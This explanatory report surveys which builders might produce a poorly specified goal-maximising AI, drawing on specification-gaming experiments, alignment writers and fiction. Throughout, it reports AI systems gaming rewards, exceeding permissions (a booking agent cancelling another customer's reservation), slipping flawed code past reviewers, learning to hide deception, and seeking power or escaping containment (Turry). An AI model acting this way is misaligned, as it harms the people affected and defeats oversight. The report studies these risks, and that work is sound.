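# Which actors would be most likely to build a poorly specified goal-maximising AI?

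## What a poorly specified goal-maximising AI is, and how to compare its possible builders

An AI system usually has an objective, something that people build, train or tell it to achieve. Often the objective is to raise a number, such as games won, minutes watched or dollars earned. If people choose the wrong number and the system is good at raising it, the results can be bad for everybody, including the person who chose it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning in 1960. The best-known version since then is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its only objective is to make as many as possible.

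The possible builders of a poorly specified goal-maximising AI range from the laboratories that train the world's most capable models to one person working with a rented model over a weekend. There is no reason to expect them to go wrong in the same way. Comparing them first requires defining some terms.

### The boat that would not finish the race

A computer can rarely measure what a builder wants, so the builder picks a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as clicks for satisfaction. An objective is poorly specified if a system can meet it in ways the builder would reject.

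The standard example of a poorly specified goal comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training programs to play video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, a reward function gives it points, and training makes the actions that earned points more likely. One of the games was a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably in front. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark.

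The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, arriving each time just as they came back. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way up the track, but its average score was still about 20% higher than human players'.

The program had not malfunctioned, since it played extremely well by the only measure it had. OpenAI had used the game's own score, which had worked well enough for people because they mostly want to race. As DeepMind (2020) later explained, the targets worked as shaping rewards, which are small rewards for partial progress. Designers add them because a program learns slowly if the only reward comes at the finish line. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that each reward equals the change in some measure of position. Under such a scheme, a boat that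 returned to its starting point would gain no net reward from the lap, whereas the targets in the lagoon rewarded the boat for every lap.

Clark and Amodei thought the general problem would persist, because it is often difficult or infeasible to specify exactly what one wants, and an easy proxy often works. They suggested having the program learn from human demonstrations, having people rate its attempts (very little feedback might have been enough here), or having it carry over a kind of common sense from many similar games. They recognised that this last approach could fail if, for example, a program learned from racing games that leaving the road loses a few points. It might then apply the same small penalty in a setting where leaving the road is much more harmful.

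### Maximisers and bounded tasks

A maximiser always prefers more of its objective, however much it already has. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a decision-theoretic definition, in which a function *u* assigns a number to every final outcome. Whatever choices the agent faces, it follows the strategy with the highest expected value of *u*. The definition doesn't restrict what *u* rewards, which could be the number of lives saved or the number of laps round a lagoon. Being a maximiser and being poorly specified are therefore separate properties, and a builder has to produce a system with both to build the kind of AI this report considers.

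A goal-maximising AI differs from a system with a bounded task, such as filling a cauldron and then stopping. But it is easy to write down a task that looks bounded and isn't. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra buckets earn no bonus, so the score has a ceiling. But suppose the broom also picks whichever action has the highest *expected* score, and it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full. Because there might be a leak, another bucket would raise that probability slightly, and so would the one after that, so the broom keeps fetching water.

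Mickey's second problem is that the broom's objective leaves out other things he cares about. Soares's list of these includes −10 if the workshop floods and −1,000,000 if someone gets killed. Suppose that adding more water raises the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% but is certain to flood the room. The broom's objective counts only the gain of 0.0009, while Mickey's also counts the loss of 10. Either flaw alone, the incomplete objective or the failure to stop at "probably full", would hardly matter. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern, which is that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values.

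A task is bounded only if something limits the effort and the means as well as the score, such as a time limit, a budget, a short list of permitted tools, or a rule to stop when the result is good enough. Without those limits, even a modest errand can go wrong. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a gym-booking agent (an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using tools, to complete a task) that tried to move up a waitlist by cancelling another customer's reservation. It used an operation in the booking software that the ordinary customer screen never showed.

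### Outer and inner misalignment

In the boat's case somebody chose a bad number, but a system can also end up with a bad goal after its builder has chosen a good one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave these two faults their usual names. Outer misalignment is a gap between what the builder wanted and the objective the builder gave the system. Inner misalignment is a gap between that objective and the goal the system has after training.

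It may seem odd that the inner kind is possible at all, since training consists of rewarding the objective. But training does not write the objective into the system. It searches for a program that scores well on the training examples, and several different programs may do that equally well. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Go to doors" and "go to red things" then earn identical scores. Put the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, and one finds out which of the two it learned. (They reserve the term for trained systems that themselves run a search for good options. Many later writers drop that condition and speak of goal misgeneralisation.)

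Experiments soon confirmed this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent's task was to fetch a coin that sat in the same place throughout training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles and went to the old spot. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the reward had been correct, because the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin. But the agent had learned to go to the end of the level.

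*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a worse case. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, it shared the world with an expert bot that visited them correctly, so following the bot was a good way to score. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own running reward. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did no harm, which illustrates how a system that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that stops working.

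Whether a fault is outer or inner misalignment affects whose care would have helped prevent it. Outer misalignment is a mistake in what someone asked for, which more care might have avoided. Inner misalignment arises in training and can occur even when the builder asked for the right thing. A business that rents a model and gives it a sensible instruction can therefore inherit a fault that it did not cause and has little means of detecting. A system can have both faults.

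Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that both are always present to some degree. They argue that no one can fully express human intentions in a formula, and that even with a perfect formula, a trained model would miss the optimum because it can represent only a limited set of functions, its training data are a finite sample of the world, and training stops short of the best available solution. If that is right, every builder would get the objective wrong to some degree, and the difference between builders would be how strongly they optimise for it. This difference matters because Maier and colleagues hold that strong optimisation can turn a small gap into a large harm, and that nobody can tell in advance at what point this will happen.

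This argument establishes that a gap exists, but not how large it is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. That system is misaligned, but it is hard to see how it would cause a catastrophe. Whether a faulty objective leads to disaster also depends on the system's abilities and surroundings, which differ enormously from builder to builder.

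### Four questions for any builder

Both developers and deployers can give an AI system a bad goal. Developers train models, and they include frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest current capability. Deployers take an existing model and give it a task in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes both groups in its explanation of misalignment, since a developer or a user may supply an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. So "actor" here covers a shopkeeper who gives an agent a sales target as well as a laboratory that trains models.

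The shopkeeper's sentence can be enough. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents built on frontier models put a performance target ahead of legal, ethical or safety limits, in some cases after recognising that they were breaking those limits.

Malice is neither necessary nor sufficient for building a poorly specified goal-maximising AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse, where a user sets out to cause harm, from misalignment, where the system causes harm that its developers did not intend. Someone who asks for harm and gets exactly that has specified the objective well. But malicious people can also specify an objective badly, and Soares argued that until researchers know how to aim advanced systems, developers with good and bad intentions will produce equally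 bad outcomes.

With that settled, one can put the same four questions to any actor:

1. Can it build or obtain a capable system?
2. Does it have a reason to maximise a number?
3. Is the number a bad proxy for what it wants?
4. Would it notice the fault and correct it in time?

An actor is a concern if the answer is yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth. A single different answer can be enough to remove an actor from the list, or at least move it well down.

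Training a capable model is expensive, but anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters. A system's access matters as much as its capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a system's surroundings that affect whether people could lose control of it: how critical the processes it works with are, what channels it has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. The gym agent's surroundings were modest, but it had one permission it should not have had.

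Fewer builders have a reason to maximise something than one might expect. A clinic needs only a limited number of letters typed, whereas a company that lives on advertising can always use more attention. Some numbers are also good proxies for what the builder wants. A chess player wants to win, so a program that maximises wins gives its builder little to complain about, at least as long as it acts only by making moves in the game.

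The fourth question is about validation, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as asking "did I build the right system?" OpenAI could answer by watching the boat go in circles. Other faults are harder to see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* imagines a coding system whose reward depends on how many of its proposed changes go live. The system learns to write changes that get past reviewers but have weak tests and flaws that surface later, after its developers have given it more permissions and less supervision. This problem does not require deception, and speed makes it worse. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) notes that agents iterate orders of magnitude faster than people do, and that every failed test or review comment reveals more about what the evaluator rewards.

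### Most likely to build one, or most likely to build a dangerous one

"Who would be most likely to build it?" can mean who is most likely to build any poorly specified maximiser, including a harmless one like the boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon to collect points, or who is most likely to build one that does great harm.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes catastrophic performance from performance that is merely detrimental. A system's performance is detrimental if it leaves people with less value than they would enjoy if nobody deployed the system. Since that includes minor harms, such as a robot knocking over a vase, the paper adds a second, usually far lower benchmark called orthogonal value. This is roughly what the world would be worth to people if its course had nothing to do with human preferences, as if nobody had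 ever cleared a field or built a hospital. The further a system lowers value from the first benchmark towards the second, the more catastrophic its performance. An equally capable system that aimed at harm could do even worse.

The two readings can differ widely, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of producing a poorly specified maximiser. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one failure. Suppose also that 100,000 hobbyists each set up an agent with a 1% chance of the same fault. They would produce about 1,000 faulty agents, most of them weak. At least one hobbyist is then practically certain to build a poorly specified maximiser, so hobbyists as a group are far more likely than the laboratories to do so.

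Suppose, again using invented numbers, that half of the laboratories' failures would be dangerous. Each laboratory then has a 2.5% chance of a dangerous failure, and the ten together have about a 22% chance of at least one. If one in 100,000 of the hobbyists' faulty agents is dangerous, the hobbyists' combined chance is about 1%, well below the laboratories'. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, it is about 63%. The two groups' chances are equal at about one in 4,000. The ranking can therefore depend on the share of small builders' agents that could do serious damage, which is very hard to estimate and will probably rise as capable models become cheaper.

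The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because laboratories borrow one another's methods. If all ten shared a fault or none did, the chance of any failure would drop from 40% to 5%, but all ten would fail together. Hobbyists are even less independent if they build on the same few models, because an inner fault in one of those models affects everyone who uses it, however carefully they word their instructions.

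## What AI safety writers say about who would build one

AI safety writers disagree about where a bad goal would come from, so they also disagree about who would build a poorly specified maximiser. Whether builders fail together or separately depends on that source too. Some writers expect a design team to make a mistake, while others think any team using the usual training methods would fail, however careful it was. Others see competition, or people who want power, as the main cause.

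### Bostrom's two builders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early answer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence could be powerful enough to defeat any attempt to stop it.
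2. Its top goal could be anything, including making as many paperclips as possible.
3. It would not choose to change that goal. If it wants X and expects to pursue Y after the change, changing would get it less X.
4. Its designers choose the goal it starts with.

Bostrom describes two ways the designers could fail. They might build the system to serve only themselves instead of humanity in general, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing its goal system. That mistake could produce an AI whose main goal is to make paperclips. It could also have a subtler result, a false utopia that looks desirable now but in which people have irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

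Only the well-meaning team is certain to have built a poorly specified system. If the selfish creators specify their goal properly, they get what they asked for and the harm falls on everyone else. But they could also make the well-meaning team's mistake. Their selfishness would then hardly matter, because a machine built only to maximise paperclips would treat its owners no better than anyone else.

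In 2003, when it was natural to imagine programmers writing a goal into a machine, Bostrom recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit, clearly identified top goal, because a friendly goal would then stay friendly. But step 3 protects a bad goal just as well, so a team that followed this advice and got the goal slightly wrong would have built a system that kept the error. Bostrom did suggest that the designers need not spell the goal out in full, because they could ask the superintelligence to help work out what they really meant. That would reduce the danger from clumsy wording, but only if the system already had the goal of serving their real intention, and somebody would have to get that goal right first.

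The paper gives no details of the team's employer, budget or deadline, but it does discuss how soon superintelligence should be built. Bostrom thought that superintelligence would probably arrive eventually if it was feasible, and that it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. He concluded that the safest course was to build it "with great care, as soon as possible". A team trying to be both careful and fast might neglect care.

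### A paperclip machine that nobody ordered

People often tell the paperclip story about a factory owner who asks for paperclips and gets far too many. The factory comes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI that manages production has the final goal of making paperclips. This version is an example of outer misalignment, and its obvious lesson is to be more careful about what you ask for.

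According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, says he had in mind an AI whose builders give it a goal other than making paperclips, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to people. The "paperclips" are tiny molecular shapes that happen to satisfy this accidental goal. Nobody asked for these shapes, so the failure is one of inner misalignment.

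It is unclear which reading came first. The earliest known mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent to a mailing list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented his paper at a conference. The message refers to a machine devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips but doesn't explain how the machine got that goal.

So on the first reading, the likely builders are people who choose objectives carelessly, and on the second, they are anyone who trains a sufficiently capable system in the usual way, whatever they intended.

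Yudkowsky and Soares take the second view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that developers do not write a modern AI's goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and they cannot read its goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the resulting goals will be only loosely related to the training objective, much as evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. They also argue that a superintelligence with such goals would have other uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and could take them. They conclude that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die.

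The first premise is fairly uncontroversial. The second has some support from the goal misgeneralisation experiments of Shah and colleagues, but the goals in those experiments weren't arbitrary. An agent that follows its partner has learned something that did go with reward during training, which is very different from pursuing molecular squiggles. The analogy with evolution also partly supports the other side, because people who drink diet cola still eat food and don't pursue sweetness above everything else. Training might likewise leave a system with several goals of moderate strength. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that one open-ended goal among the several would be enough, because more resources would always serve it. That is plausible for a system that pushes hard on every goal it has, but whether training produces such systems is part of the dispute.

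### Russell's ordinary engineer

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) blames the standard practice of AI research, so the typical builder would be a competent engineer working in the normal way. Researchers measure success by how well a machine achieves a fixed objective that people supply, and such objectives usually leave out things that people care about. Russell also thinks economic pressure will keep capabilities rising, since human-level AI could be worth many trillions of dollars.

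Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) describes how Russell reasons from current debates about Facebook, algorithmic bias and self-driving cars. He argues that these systems do what people told them to do by optimising one easily described quantity, which falls short of the full range of what people value, and that future superintelligent systems would have the same problem. The engineers in Russell's account meet the standards of their profession, unlike Bostrom's programmers, who make a big mistake by those standards.

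Russell imagines a geoengineering robot that asphyxiates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Some reviewers doubted that such a capable machine could be so obtuse. David Leslie, an ethicist who reviewed Russell's book for *Nature*, struggled to find any intelligence in the robot's behaviour, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense and values. The usual reply is that a machine can know what somebody wants without wanting it too. For example, most people who have heard of natural selection understand what it favours, but very few of them try to have as many children as possible. Current language models are good at working out what people mean, so the worry that a machine will misunderstand a request is weaker than it was in 2019. It is harder to dismiss the case in which a system understands what its builder wants but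 was rewarded in training for something else.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people prefer and learn about it from what people do. This removes the fixed objective, but an engineer who followed Russell's advice could still build a poorly specified maximiser. In the discussion under Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Steven Byrnes asked how one could be sure that such a machine had the goal "the human gets what they want", and not a proxy that would differ from it in unfamiliar situations. Shah thought this a reasonable criticism. If the machine infers preferences wrongly from behaviour, it will learn some other goal, which could be catastrophic.

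### Temptation and competition

Rohin Shah, who later led the goal misgeneralisation paper, was mainly interested in whether an intelligent system needs to pursue a goal at all. His post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One searches for the best move under the rules, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first program adapts at once, while the second keeps making lines and loses. Only the first is goal-directed, in the sense that one can predict its behaviour in a new situation by working out what would best achieve its goal.

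Shah argued that a superintelligent system need not be goal-directed in this way. People could build one that followed instructions with common sense, and so would not resist a new instruction in order to finish the old one. Or they could combine many limited services, with one spending an hour on a plan and another an hour on the next step. If such designs work, someone would have to choose the dangerous kind of system over a safer one for it to be built.

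A commenter under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* explained why somebody would:

1. At least some people pursue goals at least some of the time.
2. It is probably possible to create artificial agents that are better than people at achieving goals.
3. Some people will find it very tempting to build such agents to serve their own goals.
4. The most obvious way for others to compete with these agents, or defend against them, is to build their own.
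5. If nobody knows by then how to specify the agents' goals correctly, or how to stop them, the future will head towards the wrong goals, possibly with catastrophic results.

According to this argument, the first to build such an AI would be whoever is most tempted to, followed by anyone with a rival. These builders needn't be foolish. Some may know well that they can't specify the goal properly, but go ahead because waiting looks worse.

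The third step has held up well, since people now routinely set AI agents to work on goals of their own. The fourth is more doubtful. Someone replied in the same thread that systems which are not primarily goal-directed could be good at defence, especially if they had a head start. Wei Dai was less hopeful, arguing in an exchange with Shah that goal-directed agents provide economic efficiency "for free", whereas any alternative has to be both efficient and safe, and may come to resemble a goal-directed agent under competitive pressure.

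Shah took this seriously but pointed out that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks. He hoped to convince "all the relevant actors" of the danger, but accepted that some might build such systems anyway because they underestimated it or were in a race. This hope has two problems. A catastrophe would mostly harm other people, so a builder who compares only its own profits has no reason to count all of that harm. And persuading nearly everyone may not be enough, because a single unconvinced builder puts all the others back at step 4.

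Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputed a different part of Shah's case. According to coherence arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out by its own standards. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink. Shah had objected that this applies only to an agent that has preferences. Grace replied that coherence arguments still imply some force towards goal-directed behaviour. If so, a builder trying to make a milder system would have to keep resisting that force.

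### Failures without a culprit

Competition may also mean that no individual builder does anything very wrong. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described two versions of this in *What failure looks like* (2019).

In the first, AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure, while what they can't measure falls behind. A police force lowers reported crime at first by preventing crimes, and later by causing fewer of them to be reported. Companies raise profits at first by giving customers what they want, and eventually by manipulating them. Each proxy was a sensible choice at the time. As the systems get stronger, the proxies become less accurate measures of what people wanted, and by then society relies on the systems so heavily that it struggles to change course.

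In the second version, training happens to produce systems that seek influence. These can do well on almost any training objective, because good performance earns a system trust and wider use. Many organisations could deploy such systems without noticing anything wrong, until some shock causes many of the systems to fail at once.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, focused on the links between companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). ("Multipolar" means that there are many powerful systems, none dominant.) In his scenario, companies automate their management one after another and trade increasingly among themselves, too fast for people to follow. Eventually they consume things that people need to survive, such as drinking water and farmland. If one company holds back, a competitor takes over its business, so the outcome doesn't depend much on who runs any particular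 firm, and it would be hard to hold any one builder responsible.

Individual builders may matter more than Critch's argument suggests. The owners of his companies need water too, so an AI that served its owner well would presumably warn of the danger and help the owners negotiate a halt. If the AIs do neither, each of them is misaligned, and it makes sense again to ask who built it. If they do warn the owners and the owners still can't agree to stop, the failure is one of human cooperation. Critch's argument is strongest in that second case, because solving the technical problem for each company's AI would not be enough to prevent the disaster.

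### Would anybody build a maximiser?

All these writers expect somebody to produce a system that optimises very hard for its goal. Critics have objected that there would be no demand for one. Suppose a shop wants to know which storefront colour would appeal most to customers, and an AI spends a few days on the question and suggests light green. Nearly everyone would prefer that AI to one that spends a year on simulations and finds an exact shade that is 2% more appealing.

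They also doubt that a maximiser could survive training. Developers find good systems by trial and error, keeping what works. A system may benefit from a little undetected cheating, and might benefit enormously from taking over the world, but people would notice a wide range of behaviour between those extremes and shut the system down. Training that proceeds by small steps would not get from one extreme to the other. A system devoted to making red paint would have to rebel as soon as its owners decided to switch to blue, probably long before it could win, whereas a more flexible system would accept the change and stay in use.

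On this view, the exceptions come from people who reward bad behaviour, and only a fanatic, or at least somebody very greedy, would train a fanatical AI. A dictator might train a military AI on larger and larger massacres. The head of a company might ignore its AI's sabotage of competitors because the share price is rising. An idealist might deliberately build a single-minded system to protect the world from everyone else's AI.

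The argument assumes that AI improves gradually and that taking over the world is hard. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days. A system that improved that quickly would spend hardly any time at the stage where people could still catch it and shut it down. Progress has so far taken years, which favours the critics.

Their assumption that people will notice is shakier. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a model that cheats on the tests for its code and also falsifies some financial records. Its developers discover and penalise the cheating, but they miss the false records and so reward the model for them. The model may learn some general aversion to deception, but it may also learn which kinds of deception people check for. Either way, the developers would see less bad behaviour.

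A builder who wants only a limited amount of something can still end up with a maximiser. *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book, repeats his point that an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always gains more from checking that there really are ten than from stopping. This applies only to a system that chooses whatever has the highest expected score, and trained systems may not work like that. Companies that show billions of advertisements also have a commercial reason to keep optimising, because a 2% gain is worth far more to them than to one shop.

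### Gans and the people who want power

In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (Digitopoly, 2017), the economist Joshua Gans granted that "a random engineer could certainly end up activating" a paperclip maximiser, but he doubted that it would take over.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) sets out his reasons in a model of a "jungle" economy, where the strong simply take what they want from the weak. People have strengths *s* between 0 and 1, and *f(s)* stands for the resources of people at strength *s*. The AI starts with no power and can reach strength *y* at a cost of *c(y)*. It picks *y* to leave itself as many resources as possible for paperclips:

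∫₀ʸ *f(s)* ds − *c(y)*

With a small increase in *y*, the AI gains *f(y)* and loses *c′(y)*. In the usual paperclip catastrophe, the gain exceeds the loss at every level of *y*, so the AI keeps increasing *y* until *y* = 1 and it has taken everything.

Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power. In this model, the paperclip AI would have the same trouble controlling that stronger specialist as people have controlling a machine cleverer than themselves. The specialist would have a different goal, so it would take all the resources and leave none for paperclips. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it leaves the specialist switched off. It can safely switch on AIs that research better ways to make paperclips, and it gets its materials by trading.

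If that is right, the random engineer is fairly harmless. Gans concludes in *AI and the paperclip problem* that the greater risk is "an old-fashioned one", in which somebody creates an AI with the goal of acquiring power and it succeeds.

The reassuring half of this argument depends heavily on the added assumptions. Gans acknowledges that the result fails if an AI can improve itself as a single system and keep its original goal, and he leaves open whether it can. An AI could also avoid the problem by copying itself. Bostrom had already observed that an extra copy of an artificial mind would cost almost nothing. A thousand copies of a paperclip AI would all have the same goal, and together they could presumably do more than one could, without needing an AI that specialises in gaining power.

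The AI also wouldn't need to be sure of success, because a maximiser goes by expected value. Gans argues on Digitopoly that it would hold back unless it were "100 percent certain" that it could keep control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can make a million paperclips by trading peacefully and 10³⁰ by taking over. If failure would leave it with none, the takeover is worth attempting whenever its chance of success is above 10⁶/10³⁰, or one in 10²⁴. Gans's argument is therefore least reassuring about single-minded maximisers, the kind of AI it concerns.

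Gans's warning about people who want power doesn't depend on any of this, and it also concerns poorly specified goals. If an AI won power for its owner, it would have done what the owner asked, and the problem would be misuse. In Gans's model, however, an AI that seeks power keeps it, and the person who switched it on loses out along with everybody else. "Acquire power" is therefore a bad proxy for "acquire power for me". A person who gives an AI that goal has built a poorly specified maximiser, with an objective that is more dangerous from the start than making paperclips.

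### What each position predicts

These positions lead to different expectations about real cases.

| Position | Most likely builder | What cases should show if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A well-meaning design team | An identifiable error in the objective, which a better objective would have avoided |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Anyone who trains a capable enough system with current methods | Similar faults at careful and careless developers, even with sensible objectives |
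| Russell | Competent engineers who follow normal practice | One easily measured quantity, with the damage in what it leaves out |
| The temptation argument | Whoever gains most, followed by their rivals | Builders who know about the risk and go ahead because of a competitor |
| Christiano and Critch | Many organisations at once | Defensible decisions by each, and harm that continues when one of them stops |
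| Critics of the "fanatical" maximiser | People who reward harmful behaviour | Small or hidden faults that owners correct on discovery, unless they profit from them |
| Gans | People who want power | Owners who asked for power and then lost control of the system |

A single case can fit several rows. A company that trains its system to increase clicks because a rival does the same fits Russell's account, Christiano's account and the temptation argument equally well. What happens after somebody notices the fault is often more informative. If the company changes the objective and the harm stops, the original objective was probably to blame. If similar harm returns under a good objective, that points towards the training method. If the company understands the problem but keeps the system running for fear of losing customers, better engineering alone would not have helped.

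## Who builds the maximiser in fiction

Bostrom's 2003 paper describes well-meaning programmers without giving them an employer or a deadline. A storyteller usually has to supply both and explain why nobody stops in time. Six works published between 1947 and 2025 are detailed enough to compare. In each, a machine pursues its objective without limit and produces an outcome its makers would have rejected. Those makers range from a guilt-ridden physicist to a researcher worried about a deadline.

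### Inventors who know about the danger

Jack Williamson published *With Folded Hands* in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947. He had been thinking about the atomic bomb and how inventions made with good intentions might do terrible harm in the long run. In the story, an inventor named Sledge comes from a distant planet ruined by a war fought with weapons based on his discoveries. To prevent another such war, he builds robots called humanoids and gives them a single directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

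The humanoids guard people much more strictly than Sledge intended. They stop people from driving, using sharp tools or doing almost anything else that carries a risk, and they drug or operate on people who are unhappy about it. Some smaller risk always remains, so a machine that guards people from harm never has to stop. Obeying people might have limited all this, but the humanoids put guarding them first whenever the two conflict.

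Sledge can't correct the directive, because he built the machine that controls the humanoids so that no human could tamper with it. That was a reasonable precaution for someone who had seen what people did with his last invention, but it relied on the directive being right. Bostrom's early advice to give a superintelligence a fixed and explicit top goal has the same weakness. Sledge's best chance to catch the mistake was before he locked everyone out, including himself. By the time he tries to destroy the controlling machine, the humanoids are far too strong for him.

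*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by a writer who uses the name Iceman, is fan fiction about the cartoon *My Little Pony*, written partly to draw attention to AI safety. In the story, as summarised by the storytelling wiki TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro wants to profit from the cartoon's unexpected adult audience, so it hires Hofvarpnir Studios to make an online game. The studio's chief executive, Hanna, is one of the world's leading AI experts. She builds an AI version of the cartoon's Princess Celestia, called Celest-A.I., and gives it one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies".

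Celest-A.I. invents a way to move people's minds permanently into the game, which destroys their bodies, and it talks almost everyone into going. After the last human on Earth dies, it starts turning the planet into computers to run the game. It then spreads to other galaxies in search of more material.

Hanna knows a good deal about the danger. Loki, an AI she made for an earlier game, showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and the studio shut it down. One of her main reasons for building Celest-A.I. is to prevent somebody else's badly made AI from destroying humanity, and the plot partly justifies her concern. A depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI that is about to release a plague that would freeze every face in something like a smile, and Celest-A.I. stops it. Hanna therefore resembles the builders in the temptation argument, who go ahead without being sure of the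 goal because waiting looks worse. Hasbro's contract explains why the goal mentions ponies, but not why she wanted to build a powerful AI.

She also tries to limit what Celest-A.I. can do, but each limit fails because a key term is poorly defined. It needs a person's consent before uploading them, but the consent doesn't have to be informed or sober, so it apparently gets a man called Lars drunk to make him easier to persuade. It may not coerce anyone, but arranging events until a person wants to leave doesn't count as coercion. It must look after humans, but its definition of "human" includes one alien species and excludes others, which it breaks up for raw material.

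Hanna needed to catch these errors while writing the definitions, because the fault would have been hard to see afterwards. Loki had behaved threateningly while people could still switch it off, but Celest-A.I. is charming and its customers are mostly delighted. According to TV Tropes, some readers also miss the warning because life inside the game looks like a utopia. Bostrom's false utopia would be hard to recognise for the same reason. If the uploaded people really are happy, Hanna's mistake does the most harm to beings who never had a chance to become customers.

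### Businesses with something to sell

Sledge and Hanna are both trying to save the world, but the team in Tim Urban's story on his blog Wait But Why (2015) is trying to finish a product. The team works at Robotica, a start-up with 15 people. Its product, Turry, is a robot arm that writes notes by hand. Robotica hopes to sell Turry to companies that send advertising by post, since people are more likely to open an envelope that seems to come from a person.

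Turry practises by writing the same short message to customers over and over. After each attempt it photographs the note, compares it with thousands of handwriting samples, and gets a good or bad rating depending on whether the note is similar enough. To speed this up, the engineers tell it to produce and check "as many notes as you can" at top speed, while looking for ways to become more accurate and efficient.

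A note is good enough once its rating passes a threshold, but the number of notes has no limit. Robotica didn't want the notes themselves, which were only practice for a machine that would later write other people's letters. The objective was a sensible way to train a weak system, and the engineers left it in place as the system grew stronger.

The engineers have tried something new in Turry's self-improvement code, and it works better than anything in their earlier products. When they ask Turry what would help it, it asks for more examples of casual English. The quickest source is the internet, but the company's safety rules forbid connecting any AI that teaches itself. The engineers connect Turry for an hour anyway, because it is their most promising product and competitors are working on the same idea. They also believe it is far below human intelligence, so the connection seems harmless.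 A month later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry goes on to cover the planet with stacks of friendly notes.

If Urban is right, keeping the rule would at most have bought the engineers some time. He explains after the story that Turry was already superintelligent, had been hiding it, and had chosen the request because it could predict how the team would respond. He also thinks that any human attempt to contain such a machine would be laughable, and that Turry would have found another way out. The engineers had better opportunities in the weeks before the request, when they could have replaced the practice goal or asked why their machine was improving so fast, but they treated the speed as good news.

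Urban blames haste more than greed or ill will. He thinks developers in a race give their early systems a very simple goal just to get them working, and assume they can revise it later with safety in mind. He reports that most experts worried more about hurried creators than malicious ones, since a malicious group would have as much trouble controlling a superintelligence as anyone else.

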